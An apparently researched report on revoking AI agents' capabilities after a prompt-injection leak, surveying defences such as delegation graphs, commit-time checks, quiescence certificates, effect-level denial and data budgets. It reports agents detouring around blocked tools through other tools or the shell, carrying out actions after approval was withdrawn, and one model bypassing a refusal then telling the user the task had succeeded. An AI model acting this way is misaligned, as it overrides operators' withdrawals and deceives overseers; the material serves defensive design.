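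However, a model can fail to remember this graph accurately. Choi and colleagues gave two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, a series of grants and revocations and had them keep notes of up to 1,024 tokens. They then tested the models on 96 pairs of cases that required opposite answers, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Using their own notes, Qwen got 57 pairs right and Gemma 61. With an exact record, which also fit within the limit, they got 94 and 88. The company should therefore keep the graph in ordinary software and use that software to decide what is authorized, instead of relying on an agent's memory of who authorized it.

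A partner organisation has a different difficulty, because it can't see all of the company's records. VERA lets it check a revocation from signed evidence:

1. For each agent that keeps the permission, the evidence includes a path of signed, unrevoked edges from a root.
2. For each agent that loses it, the organisation that runs the agent supplies a signed list of every delegation the agent has accepted. Any unrevoked edge on the list must come from another agent that also loses the permission.
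3. A signed roster names everyone who had the permission before the revocation. Every name must appear either among those who keep it or among those who lose it, but not both.

If someone leaves out the billing agent's edge to make the drafting agent look disconnected, the partner rejects the evidence because the signed list still includes that edge. The software rejected all 40 such omissions in a test. It can't detect a dishonest organisation that signs conflicting evidence, and it can act only on revocations that have reached it. VERA leaves the delivery of notices to other systems.

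### Tests on agent workflows

The main tests in *VERA* use LangGraph, a framework for building workflows from several agents or processing steps. They cover 25 combinations of workflow and input, including 18 for customer support, with 20 runs per combination. The 500 runs produced 2,000 signed delegation records.

They then replayed the records and withdrew edges one at a time, 1,960 in all. VERA found exactly the right set of agents in every case. Tree cascade did so in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation in 49.0%. The limited cascade missed agents in all 880 cases where a withdrawal's effects reached another organisation. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source, VERA kept the agent authorized every time and tree cascade never did.

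VERA's perfect scores show only that the software carries out its formula correctly, because the researchers used the same formula to decide which answers were right. Tree cascade was bound to score 0 out of 320, because it always removes the agent and the researchers selected cases in which the agent should survive. The 320 cases consist of 16 different withdrawals, each repeated 20 times, and the repetitions add little because the researchers designed them to produce the same result.

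At least one agent had more than one parent, and so more than one source, in 13 of the 25 combinations, and 8 of the 25 involved sharing between organisations. The 35.7% and 49.0% figures describe only these workflows. The researchers designed the workloads, so the results don't show how common shared agents are in companies.

They also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. Of the 47 graphs they extracted, 31 had a step with more than one parent, which suggests the pattern is common in software design. But the graphs are weaker evidence about delegation, because they show which step can lead to another, not who gave whom permission. They replayed revocations only on the 18 graphs without loops, where tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of edges.

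The time needed for the calculation is small, as this table of median times on randomly generated graphs shows.

| Agents | Find who loses authority | Verify the signed evidence | Verify the complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.17 ms | 45.9 ms | 61.0 ms |
| 500 | 0.43 ms | 113.4 ms | 155.3 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.91 ms | 229.7 ms | 310.8 ms |
| 2,000 | 2.15 ms | 463.6 ms | 644.3 ms |

Checking signatures takes most of the time. A service does this once when a revocation arrives and saves the result, so the check doesn't add half a second to every email. The evidence is 65% to 69% as large as the complete graph, so a partner that checks it will learn a good deal about how the company's agents work together.

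### When one source is not enough

VERA treats any one source as sufficient. That is reasonable for payment reminders, which either Maria's assistant or the finance department may request, but it would be dangerous for a large payment that needs two approvals. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) uses the term *group delegation* for cases where an authorization is valid only if a certain number of people approve it.

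Suppose the invoice agent may make a large payment if any two of Maria, the finance manager and the director approve. Maria and the finance manager approve, and then Maria withdraws her approval. A path from the finance manager to the invoice agent still exists, so VERA's formula would allow the payment with only one approval.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a more general method. For each permission, the system records every smallest set of sources that would be sufficient:

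```
either one suffices:  {assistant} or {billing agent}
both must agree:      {Maria, finance manager}
any two of three:     {Maria, finance manager} or
                      {Maria, director} or
                      {finance manager, director}
```

After a withdrawal, the permission remains valid only if every source in at least one of these sets still authorizes it. The only set without Maria is the finance manager and the director. The director never approved, so the invoice agent must not pay once Maria withdraws.

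The system also records which set the agent is currently relying on. If someone in that set withdraws, the agent can continue only after the system makes a new decision based on another valid set. Recording the source matters even when one source is enough. The billing agent's authorization lets the drafting agent keep sending reminders, but shouldn't let it send a contract that the assistant asked it to forward. VERA's formula determines whether an agent still has a permission, but not which source's requests it may use that permission for. The mail service therefore needs to check whose authority the drafting agent is using for each message and refuse any that depends on the assistant's withdrawn permission.

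## Actions already started when the capability is withdrawn

A mail service can refuse every new request to send mail and still deliver a message it accepted a minute earlier. The company may already have corrected the grant, replaced the tokens and notified every service, but delivery of the waiting message no longer depends on those steps. Scheduled jobs, reserved payments, automatic retries and calls that a service approved just before the notice arrived can also outlast a withdrawal.

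### One queued email

Suppose the malicious email asked Maria's assistant for two documents. The assistant forwards the contract at 10:02 and, in the same minute, schedules a second message with the company's price list for 10:10. The IT department withdraws `mail.send` at 10:03. The second message goes through these stages:

1. The assistant calls the mail tool, and the gateway lets the call through.
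2. The mail service checks the token, accepts the request and puts the message in its queue.
3. The message waits until 10:10.
4. A worker, the program that empties the queue, takes the message and connects to the recipient's mail server.
5. The recipient's server accepts the message.
6. If the connection breaks before the worker gets a reply, the worker tries again later.

At 10:03 the message is already in the queue, so blocking the tool or cancelling the token has no effect on it. The IT department can delete the message while it waits, if someone checks the queue. The worker could check Maria's grant before connecting, but a worker that uses the mail service's own login doesn't need the assistant's token and may never check. Once the recipient's server has accepted the message, nobody at Maria's company can take it back. If the connection breaks, refusing a retry prevents a second copy,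 but the first may already have arrived.

The *commit point* is the last moment when a service can prevent an effect. For the price list, this is 10:10, just before the worker hands over the message. Withdrawing the capability at 10:03 reliably stops the message only if the service checks permission again at the commit point.

### Asking a service to cancel

The assistant's software could also ask the mail service to cancel the job, but the service may not comply. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server should stop processing a cancelled request, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished, doesn't recognise the request or can't cancel it. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it sends the cancellation, so the assistant could discard the only confirmation that the price list went out.

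The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a server return an identifier for a longer job, which the client uses to check progress. The extension requires the server to acknowledge a request to cancel but does not require it to stop the work. The task may still have the status `working` after the acknowledgement and may end as `completed`. The client may delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request, so an operator who needs to know what happened should keep the identifier and keep checking until the task reaches a final status.

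The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to hand tasks to one another, has the same limitation. The server will try to cancel a task but may not succeed, according to *cancelTask method*, a pub.dev page for an A2A client library. Google Cloud's *Method* reference for the A2A cancel call says clients should expect no further updates if the agent supports cancellation, but the lack of updates doesn't show whether an email went out.

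Agent software can report that work has stopped when it hasn't. Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. In all six, a tool could still cause an effect after the framework had reported a cancellation, and in three, this could also happen after a reported timeout.

Cancellation is also a poor substitute for revoking one capability, because it applies to a whole request or task. If one task sends a reply and updates Maria's calendar, cancelling the task may stop both actions.

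### Checking permission at the commit point

Even if a service checks permission again shortly before acting, the permission can be withdrawn between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes *commit-time authorization*, which makes the check and the effect one indivisible step. In a database, the service would check the permission and write the change in the same transaction, so a withdrawal comes either before both or after both.

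The check covers more than whether a permission still exists. For an email, the service might require all of these:

```
grant        the approval to send this message is still active
premise      the attached file is the version Maria approved
dependency   Maria has finished reviewing the draft
binding      recipient, text and attachment match the approval
eligibility  nobody has cancelled the task behind the message
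```

The same approval must meet all five conditions. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. A service that checks each condition separately will find that approval 3 is active and that approval 4 is for the current version, so it will allow the action even though no active approval covers version 8. To prevent this, every piece of evidence has to identify the approval it belongs to. The action can still go ahead if a different approval meets all the conditions by itself.

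A monitor called CommitGate collects signed evidence from the systems responsible for that evidence, never from the agent, and checks for one complete approval. The result is provisional because the service has to check again as it makes the change.

The mail service can't include another server's records in its own transaction. If the authorization server is separate, it can issue a *reservation*, which allows one exact action, works once and expires. The mail service uses up the reservation in the same step as the action. A reservation can outlive a withdrawal, but the action must happen within this time of its issue:

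```
reservation lifetime + 2 × maximum clock error
```

With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1.02 seconds. To stop the action sooner, the services need revocable reservations or a way to carry out the final step together.

For the price list, the worker should request the reservation at 10:10 rather than when the assistant schedules the message, because a reservation held from 10:02 to 10:10 would recreate the original problem.

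### Evidence for commit-time checks

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the user's approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a relevant change. For example, a user approved running a script, and OpenClaw still ran it after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that the fault occurs in real products but not how common it is.

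In an experiment with 18 office-style tasks, the owner of an approval or another relevant fact changed it while an agent was working. The agent's instructions allowed it to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized change when the service didn't check at the commit point.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice sent to the agent | Status tool available |
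|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because they leave out runs that its provider refused to answer. Without a notice, the agents could not detect that an approval had been withdrawn, so the first column partly reflects missing information. The results with notices show that capable models usually comply when they know about the withdrawal. The status tool helped GPT much more than Sonnet, largely because GPT checked it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in only 12.

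A notice can't stop a request that the agent has already sent. In 12 of the 15 unauthorized changes that Qwen completed after a notice, the model had requested the final change together with the preparation, before the notice could reach it. Similarly, notifying the assistant can't stop the price list from going out, because the assistant has no further part in sending it.

Another test, using separate approval and ticket services, compared an ordinary second check with a reservation. When the owner withdrew approval before the second check, the check stopped all 15 changes. When the withdrawal came between the check and the write, the check stopped none of the 15, while the reservation stopped all 15. Those withdrawals all came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals during a reservation's lifetime only with simulated time.

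LangChain, a common framework for building agents, shows why the agent can't be responsible for the last check. Its approval feature pauses a tool call for a person to review, then runs the call without rechecking the approval or the outside data. The model gets no turn between the review and the call. In 23 runs where something changed during that pause, LangChain made 28 changes without valid authority. CommitGate's adapter blocked all 28 in the matching runs.

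An agent can keep working after being refused at the commit point. In a coding test, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the production system. With a permission check in place, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts in total, and none reached production. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested. Without the check, all 12 runs published to production with code that passed every test, so they would have looked successful from the test results alone.

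As with PORTICO and VERA, the perfect results for the protected services follow from the design, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The method still fails if the company leaves a relevant fact out of its rules or if an agent can reach the resource without going through the check.

CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Short reservations can expire before the service uses them, but on separate cloud machines, every attempt with a 300-millisecond reservation succeeded when workers changed different records. When 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change made the others' reservations out of date. Separate emails shouldn't conflict this way.

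### Showing that nothing more can happen

A check at the commit point determines whether one message is sent. After the withdrawal, the IT department also needs to know whether anything else is still pending, such as another scheduled message, a job at a partner company or a half-finished payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, sets out a protocol for checking this. The protocol covers one source of authority, which they call a root, at a time. It produces a certificate when that root can no longer cause new effects, a state they call *quiescence*.

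The certificate is necessary because several signs that an action has stopped can be misleading. In the paper's opening example, an agent puts a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with a service. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. Even so, the remote worker can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a finished action.

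Each source has a numbered period of authority, called an *epoch*, and everything done under the source carries that number. PORTICO uses the same word for the life of a temporary permission within a task, but here an epoch covers the whole source. To end an epoch:

1. The authorization server records a *cut*. In one step, it ends the current epoch, stops issuing authority under it, and fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages already travelling between them.
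2. It finds all the work that relies on the ended epoch, including tokens, tasks, queued messages, timers, retries and reservations.
3. Each service learns of the cut and sets up a *barrier*. From then on, it refuses any action that relies on the ended epoch.
4. Each service accounts for the affected work. It stops the work, moves it to another valid source, or issues a receipt for an action that it accepted before the barrier.
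5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The cut doesn't stop anything at the mail service until the barrier is in place. If Maria's source is in epoch 7, the price list's history could be:

```
10:02:30  mail service queues the price list      epoch 7
10:03:00  cut                                     epoch 7 ends
10:03:02  mail service sets up its barrier
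10:10:00  worker tries to send the price list     refused
```

If the service commits to another message at 10:03:01, that message may still go out, but the service must issue a receipt for it. The protocol compares times only within a single service, so the mail service and the authorization server don't need matching clocks.

The result at 10:10 also depends on where the mail service places its commit point. If the service treats the acceptance at 10:02:30 as final and the worker never checks again, the price list counts as an action accepted before the barrier. The service issues a receipt and the verifier can certify quiescence, but the price list still goes out at 10:10. The certificate rules out new decisions under the old epoch but allows the service to complete earlier ones. Companies that use the protocol for scheduled mail should therefore place the commit point at the moment of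 sending.

### Messages in transit and shared work

A message can escape notice while it moves between two services. Suppose the mail service hands the price list to a partner's delivery service. While the message is in transit, both services correctly report an empty queue, because it has left the first and not yet reached the second.

Zhu and Wang therefore give every handover a unique identifier. The sender records it once, before the cut, and the receiving side later records exactly one outcome: it accepted the message, refused it at the barrier or let it expire. The verifier then requires three lists to match:

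```
identifiers sent = identifiers listed at the cut
                 = identifiers with a final outcome
```

Comparing identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because one missing message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal. If the partner accepts a message, it also has to account for what happens to that message next.

Some waiting actions, such as a payment reminder that the finance department also approved, may have another valid source of authorization. The service can move each one to that source with a new decision and a single-use receipt. The action and its limits must stay exactly the same, so nobody can use the transfer to change the recipient or attach another file. The price list has no second source, so it can't continue, and neither can an action that needed both sources together.

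The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has supplied its evidence, and everything is accounted for.
- **Not quiescent:** something that relies on the ended epoch is known to be active, or a service accepted such an action after its barrier.
- **Indeterminate:** nothing is known to be active, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting doesn't turn either of the last two verdicts into the first. If a partner hasn't answered after a week, the verdict is still indeterminate.

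The protocol asks a lot of the services, as these requirements show.

| What may remain | Evidence needed | What would leave the result uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message or scheduled job | A barrier on the queue, a log without gaps and a final receipt for each accepted message | A forgotten schedule or a worker that ignores the barrier |
| Reservation | A check both when reserving and when committing, and a final result | Doubt about whether the reservation became a completed action |
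| MCP task | A final status, a record of work passed on and a barrier where effects occur | An acknowledgement of cancellation and nothing more |
| A2A task | A final status or refusal, and a record of helpers | An agent that can't cancel or doesn't list its helpers |
| Token | A record of its withdrawal and of every token derived from it | An unknown derived token or a service that relies on old answers |

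Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly certifies quiescence if nine assumptions hold, including that the list of services is complete, every protected action passes through a barrier, and the reports are genuine. However, one permanently unavailable partner can prevent the protocol from ever reaching a verdict of quiescence.

### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases, and all had the expected outcome. The most informative cases all used the same late action. A separate worker process scheduled it, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway.

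| What the operator did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled and made the cut, but set up no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled, made the cut and set up the barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

The same late action was also refused in two further cases, one after the system restarted and one while a second process still held an outdated copy of the records. Other cases covered missing evidence, shared work and messages in transit.

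A second, separately written program checked the recorded history of each case and agreed with all 17 outcomes. The researchers then altered the histories in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the hashes so they wouldn't expose the changes. The checker rejected all 44, so it was examining the events themselves.

A suite this small can show that the implementation follows its rules in the chosen cases. The first three rows are also clear evidence that the barrier stops a late action and cancellation doesn't. But Zhu and Wang chose the cases and defined the correct results, so passing 17 out of 17 doesn't indicate how reliable the protocol would be in use. The actions only wrote harmless records to a local file. No real mail service, MCP server or A2A agent took part, so the tests don't show whether such services could supply the evidence in the table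 above, or how long a revocation takes to reach many services.

### Using the protocol for one capability

As described, the protocol retires a whole source. If Maria's grant is a single source, ending its epoch stops all five of the assistant's capabilities. The company could instead keep a separate source record for each:

```
maria-17/calendar.read   epoch 3   active
maria-17/mail.read       epoch 3   active
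maria-17/mail.send       epoch 7   ended
maria-17/repo.write      epoch 2   active
maria-17/invoices.pay    epoch 5   active
```

The protocol's rules appear to allow a separate source for each capability. An action can depend on several sources at once, so a job that reads a message and then forwards it would need both `mail.read` and `mail.send`, and would stop when either ended. Zhu and Wang also prove that ending one source doesn't affect a certificate for an unrelated one, but they didn't test sources divided by capability.

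Numbered epochs would also make it safer to restore a capability. Suppose the assistant had scheduled the price list to go out next week, and the IT department restores `mail.send` before then. A worker that checks only whether sending is currently allowed would send the list. With epochs, the restored permission belongs to epoch 8, so the barrier would still block the list, which was scheduled in epoch 7.

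The main difficulty is record-keeping. Two thousand employees with five capabilities each would need 10,000 source records, which is few for a database. Labeling every queued message, timer and reservation with the particular capability it relies on is harder. If a partner's system records only that a job came from `maria-17`, the verifier can't determine whether the job depends on the sending capability, so the verdict is indeterminate. To stop only the drafting agent, the company would also need a source record for that agent.

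### Effects that revocation can't reach

None of these methods brings back the contract the assistant sent at 10:02. Revocation prevents later actions, and repairing an earlier one takes a new action with its own permission. The company might change the terms of the contract, ask the recipient to delete the file or, after a wrong payment, request a refund. A remedy may need the capability the company has just withdrawn. The assistant can no longer email the people affected, so Maria will have to write to them herself.

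Maria's company also can't certify a service that gives no evidence of what it still holds. Suppose the partner's delivery service offers no list of waiting messages, no barrier and no final receipts. It might hold nothing from the assistant, or it might hold a message that will go out tonight. The company would observe the same thing in both cases, so any verifier that certified the service in the first case would also wrongly certify it in the second.

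The company can limit this problem by keeping scheduled messages in its own queue and passing each one to the partner only when it is due. The price list would then still be in the company's queue at 10:03.

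## What the remaining capabilities still allow

Withdrawing `mail.send` and removing the mail tool may not be enough to stop Maria's assistant from sending mail, because a tool is only one way to produce an effect. The assistant may still reach a mail service through a tool that runs commands, through a browser where Maria is logged in, or by asking another agent. The company therefore needs a stricter test than whether the tool is gone:

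```
an effect is disabled only if no remaining capability,
alone or in combination, can produce it
```

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) reports a version of this test on a commercial coding agent. The agent listed the 143 tools it had in one session and sorted their effects into ten classes, such as writing a file, reaching the network and contacting a person. For each class, Takashita then removed every tool listed as having that effect, except the shell, a general tool for running commands. Five of the ten effects were still possible through the shell. The other five, including contacting a person, were not, because each needed a login that the shell didn't have. The proportion is weak evidence about other agents, because it comes from one session and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions without trying them. But the result suggests that keeping the mail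 login away from the assistant's general tools matters more than removing tools by name.

To apply the test to Maria's assistant, the company first has to decide which effect it wants to stop. If it wants to stop agents from sending mail from Maria's mailbox, the mail service can enforce that by refusing every agent that acts for her. If it wants to stop agents from passing company documents to outsiders, it has to review every remaining capability.

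| What the assistant still has | What the company should check |
|---|---|
| `calendar.read` | Whether the permission really excludes sending or changing invitations |
| `mail.read` | Which confidential documents it supplies to the other capabilities |
| `repo.write` | Who can read the repository, and what other software acts on changes to it |
| `invoices.pay` | What information a payment carries to the recipient |
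| A command tool or browser | Which services it can reach, and whose login it uses |
| Access to other agents | Whether any agent that accepts its requests can still send |

The number of combinations grows from 15 with four capabilities to more than a million with twenty, so it is easier to start from an unwanted effect and work backwards through everything that could cause it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of security incidents at three AI companies, likewise recommends reviewing what an agent can reach by combining its capabilities, instead of inspecting tools one at a time.

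The company also needs to know what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may use, the data it may send, who may receive that data and what the tool may change. Someone has to keep these lists up to date, because a tool that starts forwarding data to another service gives data a new route out of the company, even if the tool's name and inputs stay the same.

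### Blocking a tool or denying an effect

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using real agent software and invented customer records. A user asked the agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside vendor collected every night. Company policy prohibited putting the list there. One version of the policy blocked only the tool for moving files into that folder, while the other blocked every tool that could write there.

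With the narrow rule, two of the three models used a different file tool from the start in 21 of 40 runs. In those runs, they never triggered the rule and always put the list in the folder. The third model, GPT-4o mini, always tried the blocked tool first. When it was told only that policy prohibited the action, it stopped in all ten runs. When it was also told to try another tool, the list reached the folder in nine of ten runs, through a third tool that was named in neither the rule nor the suggestion. With the broad rule, the list never reached the folder in 60 runs.

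The broad rule worked because its list of tools was complete, which is hard to guarantee. Many rules are much narrower. Lian and colleagues found 468 rules against shell commands in public policy files for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, and 437 of them matched only the beginning or pattern of a command. The researchers recommend *effect-level denial*, in which the software around the model records the effect it refused and refuses every later call that would produce the same effect, whichever tool the agent uses.

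Blocking one action can leave the rest of the task intact. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), researchers told an agent to carry out both an ordinary task and a prohibited action in 24 scenarios. The agent carried out the prohibited action in 21 scenarios without a check, and in none when a check ran just before each action took effect. In one scenario, the agent created a lunch appointment with or without the check, but the check stopped it from forwarding a private email. Under the benchmark's own scoring, 4 of the 24 checked runs still counted as violations, so blocking the exact action didn't always prevent the harm.

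### Forbidding a combination

The assistant needed two permissions to leak the contract, one to read it and one to send it. The company could withdraw either permission, or leave both in place and forbid the assistant to use them together, which would restrict the assistant less.

The simplest method is to check for bad combinations when granting permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that does this. If a proposed set includes both reading a database and sending email outside the company, the filter removes the sending permission. This check has to run again whenever someone adds a tool. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) points out that an agent can use all its installed add-ons in the same session, so two add-ons that are harmless on their own may form a forbidden combination.

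In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a gateway outside the model instead checks combinations of actions as the agent works. It records the types of action the agent has taken in the current session and refuses any new action that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also forbid longer sequences in which no pair of actions is a problem on its own.

The restrictions follow the work to other agents. Each agent has a scope with four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted actions *A*, permitted classes of data *D* and forbidden pairs *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines their scopes:

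```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The drafting agent can therefore do only what both scopes allow, and it has to obey the forbidden pairs from both.

Muruaga proves that if every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list, no permitted sequence of actions can cause such an outcome, because the gateway would refuse the second action of the pair. The proof assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time and that the list stays fixed during a session, so it doesn't cover a ban that the IT department adds while the assistant is working.

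To test the gateway without relying on a model to fall for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate step. The gateway reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. On a second benchmark, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list. The method does little against attacks that need only one permitted action, and 60.4% of those still succeeded with the complete list. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some blocked actions. The history covers only one session, so an agent that reads a document in one session can send it in the next.

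A forbidden pair is a poor fit for Maria's assistant, whose job includes reading and answering messages from outsiders. A ban on reading and then sending outside would stop it after the first message. Muruaga lets a session declare in advance that it needs both actions, but that declaration removes the ban.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, track the data instead of the actions. Their software sits between the agent and its MCP tools and attaches a *budget* to each piece of information, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them may go:

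```
contract        show to Maria, send inside the company
meeting time    show to Maria, send inside or outside
summary of both show to Maria, send inside the company
```

In general, if a tool *t* turns inputs *x₁* to *xₖ* into an output *y*, the budget of *y* is:

```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ ... ∩ B(xk)
```

The company sets `Pass(t)`, a limit for the tool's output, in a *manifest* that describes what each tool reads and where it can send data. Each step can only keep or shrink the budget, so rewriting or summarising the contract never makes it sendable. A person can issue a signed exemption for a single use.

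Because the software can't determine which parts of a model's context influenced its output, it applies the strictest budget in the context to everything the model writes afterwards. Once the assistant had read the contract, it couldn't send even a meeting time to an outsider. Clearing the context between tasks lowered the rate of these wrongful blocks from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult but legitimate tasks.

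Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, running each task three times. ChainCaps lowered the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The models still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. The remaining failures mostly involved shell commands, scripts and planted instructions, partly because the software doesn't detect everything a command does. The results also depended heavily on the manifests. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, but naive ones blocked only 27.3% and let agents finish just half of the ordinary tasks.

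ChainCaps is the better design for the leaked contract because the assistant could keep answering outsiders as long as its replies didn't draw on confidential documents. However, the company would have to label those documents correctly first, so withdrawing `mail.send` is quicker on the day of the leak.

### How a withdrawn capability comes back

A withdrawal can also fail later, when someone restores the permission without meaning to. The Model Context Protocol makes this more likely. Suppose all the assistant's tools are behind one MCP server, and a week after the leak the assistant tries to create a calendar event. The server refuses and names the missing scope, `calendar.write`. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that acts for a user should then ask for that scope together with every scope it has requested before:

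```
requested before:  calendar.read mail.read mail.send
                   repo.write invoices.pay
named in refusal:  calendar.write
new request:       all six
```

The request includes `mail.send` even though the assistant has not tried to send anything, and Maria may approve the whole list because she wants the calendar event. The rule is meant to keep clients from losing old permissions when they ask for new ones, but it doesn't exclude permissions that someone withdrew on purpose. The specification also tells clients to stop after a few failed attempts, which prevents endless requests but doesn't help if Maria approves the first one.

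The company also takes a risk if it reinstalls the assistant from last month's settings. The assistant will again request five scopes, possibly under a new client identifier with no record of the withdrawal. Some agents also read permissions from files in the project they are working on. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model, warns that a repository can then grant itself rights, and recommends ignoring any such permission until a person has marked the folder as trusted.

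An agent's own notes can also preserve an old permission. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested what happened when an agent's memory returned a policy that was no longer in force. With no defence, the agents carried out the tested tool action in 62 of 360 trials. The number was the same when a guardrail refused dangerous shell commands but left the old policy in the context. After withdrawing a permission, the company should therefore remove old approvals from the assistant's memory as well as from the authorization server.

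### A denial that outlasts the grant

Marking `mail.send` as withdrawn inside Maria's grant isn't enough, because the mark disappears if she deletes the grant and approves a new one. The company needs to store the denial separately. In a simplified format, it could be:

```
effect       send mail from mailbox/maria
applies to   any agent acting for maria
set by       it-department, 4 Dec 2026
reason       contract sent to an outside address
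lifted by    it-department only
review on    11 Dec 2026
```

The denial applies to any agent that acts for Maria, so it also covers a reinstalled assistant with a new identifier. The authorization server should check the record before it shows her an approval page or issues a token, and the mail service should check it before sending.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires that software apply prohibitions before it consults anything that could allow an action, including a request for approval, and that no later step reverse a refusal. The study reports that its own software doesn't yet meet the first requirement in every case.

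The record also has to specify who may lift the denial. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose among permitted actions from the authority to extend its permissions. The assistant can look up a customer's address in a company directory, but finding the address doesn't give it permission to write to that customer. By the same reasoning, nothing the assistant reads or remembers should be able to lift the denial. Maria may ask to have sending restored, but the IT department should decide, since it knows why the permission was withdrawn.

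A lasting denial can cause trouble if nobody can explain or remove it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which examines public reports about AI coding agents, describes users who authorised specific deletions that the software then refused, saying only "blocked by policy". In another case, the software kept a denial only in temporary memory, so nobody could recover it later. The record above includes a reason and a review date to prevent such problems.

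### Tasks left half done

Suppose the assistant has just paid an invoice and loses `mail.send` before it can tell the supplier. The task is unfinished, but the assistant must not treat the unsent confirmation as a failed payment and pay again. Services often detect duplicate requests by their identifiers, but Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may change the inputs, split the request or switch tools when it retries, so the service may not recognise the repetition.

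The company should find the unfinished tasks that depend on the withdrawn capability and give the remaining steps to a person. It can be less strict about reversible steps. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

The assistant also needs a clear error message. In the three agent products that Lian and colleagues examined, refusals and technical faults both reach the model as ordinary text. Trying another tool is sensible after a fault but wrong after a refusal. All nine models they tested tried another tool less often after refusals than after faults. But when the refusal included one sentence suggesting another tool, seven of the nine produced the forbidden effect in 46% to 100% of runs. At least 62 of 403 refusal messages in the public Gemini CLI files suggested another way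 to continue, though most of these suggestions were harmless.

A better message for the assistant would be:

```
{
  "status": "denied",
  "reason": "withdrawn by the IT department",
  "effect": "send mail from Maria's mailbox",
  "applies_to": "all tools and agents, until lifted",
  "retry": false,
  "action": "stop this step and report it to Maria"
}
```

The last line gives the assistant an acceptable way to finish. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* argues that an agent with an impossible task needs one, because otherwise it keeps searching and becomes more likely to test its limits. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents that hit a block on network access were refused an average of 10.5 times per attempt at a task. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets the operator choose what an agent does after a refusal, including asking the user for the permission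 or retrying until it is granted. Neither of these is suitable when the company has deliberately withdrawn the permission.

Clear wording alone isn't enough. Lian and colleagues tested several remedies on four models, using refusals that included a suggestion. The table shows how often the models produced a forbidden high-risk effect and how often they still recovered from ordinary faults.

| Remedy | Forbidden effect | Recovery from faults |
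|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Structured message stating what is denied and for how long | 44% | 77% |
| Second model that reviews each call | 7% | 9% |
| No suggestions in refusals | 18% | 82% |
| No suggestions, and a record of denied effects | 0% | 82% |

The zero follows from the design because the researchers gave the software an exact test for each forbidden effect. A company would have to write such tests itself. The 82% is more informative because it means the record didn't stop agents from working around real faults.

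The company also shouldn't rely on the assistant to report the loss. In all nine runs of the vendor folder experiment where GPT-4o mini got around the refusal, it told the user that the task had succeeded and never mentioned the policy. The mail service or gateway should notify Maria directly.

### Partial or full revocation

The main objection to partial revocation is that it may leave an untrustworthy agent with authority. The next malicious email could contain a payment request, and the assistant can still make payments. Muruaga's results support the objection, since most attacks that needed only one permitted action got past the gateway.

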